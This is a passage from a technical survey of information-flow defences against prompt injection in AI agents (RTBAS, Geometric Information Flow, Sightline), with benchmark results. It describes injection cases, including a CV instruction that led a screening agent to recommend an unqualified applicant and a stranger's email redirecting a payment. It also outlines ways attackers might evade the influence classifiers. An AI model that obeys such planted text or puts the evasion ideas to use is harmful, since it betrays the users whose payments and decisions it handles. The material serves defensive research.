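To reduce the label creep described earlier, a system has to determine which inputs influenced a response. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through a model an open problem and proposes two approaches. One replaces each label with an estimate of how much information the output carries about each input. The other removes or alters an input and measures how the distribution of actions changes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) takes a coarse version of the first approach, sorting model calls into five levels that range from outputs that reveal nothing about an input to outputs that preserve it fully.

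Siddiqui and co-authors proposed the earliest method here in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system finds the messages that influence a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The method doesn't need to quantify influence, and the new response can carry a less restrictive label because the other messages weren't in the model's input.

Finding the subset is expensive. According to Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, the basic method may have to try every combination of inputs, and even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. It also labels only the response and doesn't cover tool calls. Their own system, RTBAS, uses a single screening step before each tool call:

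1. A screener marks the parts of the context that the next step seems to depend on.
2. The program joins the labels of those parts.
3. The program redacts everything whose label may not flow to that joined label.
4. The model writes the tool call from what remains, and the call carries the joined label.

If the screener marks only the manager's request and the approved supplier list, the joined label is T. The program then removes every email, including the stranger's notice, before the model chooses a payment. If the screener also marks the genuine invoice, the joined label is U, so the notice stays in the context too and the payment needs the manager's confirmation.

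Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistaken screener can't compromise security. If it misses an email that matters, the model works without that email. If it marks too much, the user gets unnecessary requests for confirmation. This is largely right, because the label comes from what the model read. But the screener reads the untrusted text, so a stranger could write an email that looks relevant and turn an automatic payment into one that needs confirmation.

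They tried a second language model and a small neural network as screeners. The network's input combines attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. The network classified 81% of its test examples correctly.

With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy in 629 attacked runs on AgentDojo. It did not stop an injection in text that the labels attributed to the user, because the policy allowed it. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell by 7.4% with the attention screener and 10% with the language model. The Slack tasks were affected most, with only 33% and 22% completed, respectively, because many of them involve acting on the contents of untrusted websites. In these tests, the program skipped blocked calls without asking anyone to confirm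 them.

RTBAS can tolerate an 81% accurate classifier because it redacts the text whose labels it drops. If it dropped the labels but kept the text, each email the classifier missed could influence a payment labelled T.

### Geometric Information Flow

Štorek and colleagues introduced Geometric Information Flow (GIF) in June 2026. It measures how sensitive a model's output is to one piece of its input. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF adds a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage, such as the stranger's notice, and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. It defines the passage's influence as the mutual information between the noise and the next token.

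In symbols, let v be the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction, and let y be the next token. The target is I(v; y). It is zero exactly when the noise makes no difference to the next token, but computing it would require averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the model near the actual prompt:

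1. The Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives. For small noise, Jv is approximately the change in the model's internal state just before it scores the possible next tokens.
2. The matrix W converts that internal state into scores for the tokens.
3. The Fisher matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities, measures how much a change in the scores changes those probabilities.
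4. Together they give M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. The quantity ½vᵀMv is approximately how far the noise v moves the output distribution.

They then replace the model with a Gaussian channel, which multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and adds more random noise to the result. They choose the matrix so that the channel responds to small changes as the model does. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula, and they use it as the measure:

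GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues λᵢ of M give the model's sensitivity in different directions. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

The main theorem, checked in Lean, concerns what happens as the noise shrinks:

I(v; y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)   as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. Štorek and colleagues call this local soundness, meaning that GIF doesn't underestimate the influence of sufficiently small noise.

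The main example is an agent that screens job applicants. The employer requires five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. The applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 bits to the employer's criteria and 16 bits to the rest of the context.

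These bits measure how well the output would reveal random noise in the embeddings, and they depend on the chosen τ. So, unlike the 46.5 bits of an account identifier, they don't count the outcomes available to the applicant. Comparing the three passages is more informative than any single number.

Computing even the approximation exactly takes thousands of backward passes through a large model, so GIF estimates the trace of M, the sum of its eigenvalues, by random sampling. On 150 tokens from AgentDojo tool calls, the version that used the least computation ranked the sources of influence almost as the exact calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.957. Accurate scores required more samples.

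### How well GIF finds injections

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on AgentDojo and MSB, which contain prompt injections, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents leak private data. The agents used six open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen 3, two of GPT-OSS, and Gemma 4 31B. The six baselines included language models used as judges, RTBAS's attention method and a simpler gradient method.

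In the first test, they ranked the input tokens by their influence on each tool call and checked how many of the top tokens came from the injected text or the private data. A good ranking should put more of these tokens at the top in runs where the agent broke the policy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The averages over all models and benchmarks were:

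| Top tokens inspected | GIF | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

GIF cost an average of $15.98 per model, compared with $147.90 for GPT-5.5. It also clearly beat RTBAS's attention method. On MSB, however, the simpler gradient method did almost as well as the full calculation.

This test uses the benchmark's record of which tokens were malicious, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. In the second test, GIF picked the one to three most influential passages, and a language model read them and decided whether to allow the call. Across models and metrics, this performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as giving the same model the entire run. Using a single passage cut the number of tokens by 63% to 73% on AgentDojo and MSB. Qwen 3 8B benefited most, and with three passages it could match GPT-5.5 on these two benchmarks at less than an eightieth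 of the cost. But the final decision is again made by a model that reads the attacker's text, so it isn't a robust check in the sense of the previous section.

GIF can also reveal an attack that a benchmark counts as failed. In one AgentDojo run, an injection told the agent to send the contents of a particular email to an outside address. The agent instead sent the details of a calendar event to that address. The benchmark recorded no successful attack, but GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient's address to the injected text.

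The method needs a model's internals, which companies rarely release. Štorek and colleagues therefore used the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse runs of Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 points. This substitution is useful in practice, but the theorem then applies to the small model and gives no bound for the larger model that produced the run.

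### Following attention in Sightline

*Sightline*, the November 2026 paper whose system removes unnecessary labels, starts from the structure of a transformer, the usual design of a language model. A transformer handles most calculations separately for each token position. Information moves between positions only through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over earlier positions. For one head, the paper proves:

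‖∂o_t / ∂h_s‖ ≤ a_ts · c_ts

The left side measures how strongly a small change at position s can affect the head's output at a later position t. The attention weight is a_ts, and c_ts depends on the model's parameters and internal state. Applying this through all the layers bounds the influence of a whole passage. If no chain of attention leads from the passage to the output, small changes to the passage have no first-order effect on the output.

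In practice, the model attends to every passage at least a little, so the bound rarely reaches zero. A head can also attend strongly to text that it doesn't use. Sightline therefore trains a classifier on each head's attention to a passage, using examples in which three language models had judged whether the passage affected the output.

In a second step, Sightline sets the score threshold below which it drops a label. Suppose the developer has examples from 999 families of related software repositories and wants to miss at most 1% of real influences. Sightline draws one real influence from each family, sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new family resembles the others, a real influence drawn from it falls below the threshold with probability at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor one can drop few labels without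 exceeding the limit.

On prompts from 2,103 repository families and four models, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. The best competing method on each model removed 22.4% to 37.7%. Sightline also detected all 476 cases in which an output copied a unique planted value. But only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these prompts had no influence, so Sightline removed roughly 5% to 9% of all labels.

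The AgentDojo test described earlier allowed a higher miss rate of 5%. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of the 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

*Sightline* ranks RTBAS's attention method above GIF on the repository prompts, whereas Štorek and colleagues found the opposite order. The tasks differ, since one is to determine whether any input affected an output and the other is to find injected tokens in agent runs. *Sightline* also retrained RTBAS's network on its own examples. Each paper reimplemented its competitors and found its own method best, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

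### Small changes and whole emails

GIF's theorem and Sightline's attention bound both describe small changes around one prompt, but an attacker can replace the entire email. Even swapping one word for another moves the embedding by a fixed distance, and GIF's theorem doesn't give the size of the error term at that distance.

*Sightline* proves that a measurement near one prompt can be almost zero even when the text decides the outcome. Its example translates easily to the invoice. Suppose a number x represents the email, and the model chooses between the approved account and the stranger's account. The approved account has the score 20x and the stranger's has the score 0. GIF's matrix M is then the single number 400p(1 − p), where p is the probability of paying the approved account:

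| Email | x | Chance of paying the stranger | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000008 |
| Ambiguous message | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Stranger's notice | −1 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000008 |

The email completely determines the payment, but M is close to zero for both the genuine invoice and the successful attack. In each case the model assigns its output such a high probability that a small change to the email makes no difference.

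The same problem appears with real models. On the 20% of outputs where the models were most confident, *Sightline* reports an AUROC of 62.5% to 75.3% for GIF, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for its own method. Attention weights don't shrink just because the model is confident about the next token. But *Sightline* also proves that a passage can receive almost no attention even when replacing it with a different passage would change the output.

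Removing the email and running the model again tests the effect of a large change, but it can miss the email's influence if the same content appears twice. If a stranger sends two identical notices, removing either one may leave the payment unchanged, so the test would detect no influence from either. When *Sightline* added two extra copies of a value to a prompt, the AUROC of this removal test fell from over 92% to between 54.0% and 68.8%.

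Sightline's 1% limit is an average over cases that resemble the calibration data, so an attacker who knows the system can look for text whose influence the classifier misses. In the data for Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 real influences received noticeable attention from at least 11 heads, which suggests that evasion may be difficult. But those examples came from ordinary software, not from people trying to evade the classifier.

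So none of these scores can justify relabelling a payment from U to T while the email remains in the context. A score can help choose what to delete, as in RTBAS, because the label then depends on the remaining text, not on the score's accuracy. A score can also justify a warning. If the stranger's notice has a strong measured influence on the account number, that is good reason for the monitor to hold the payment and show the manager that passage. If the measured influence is weak, the monitor should still check the account against the approved list.
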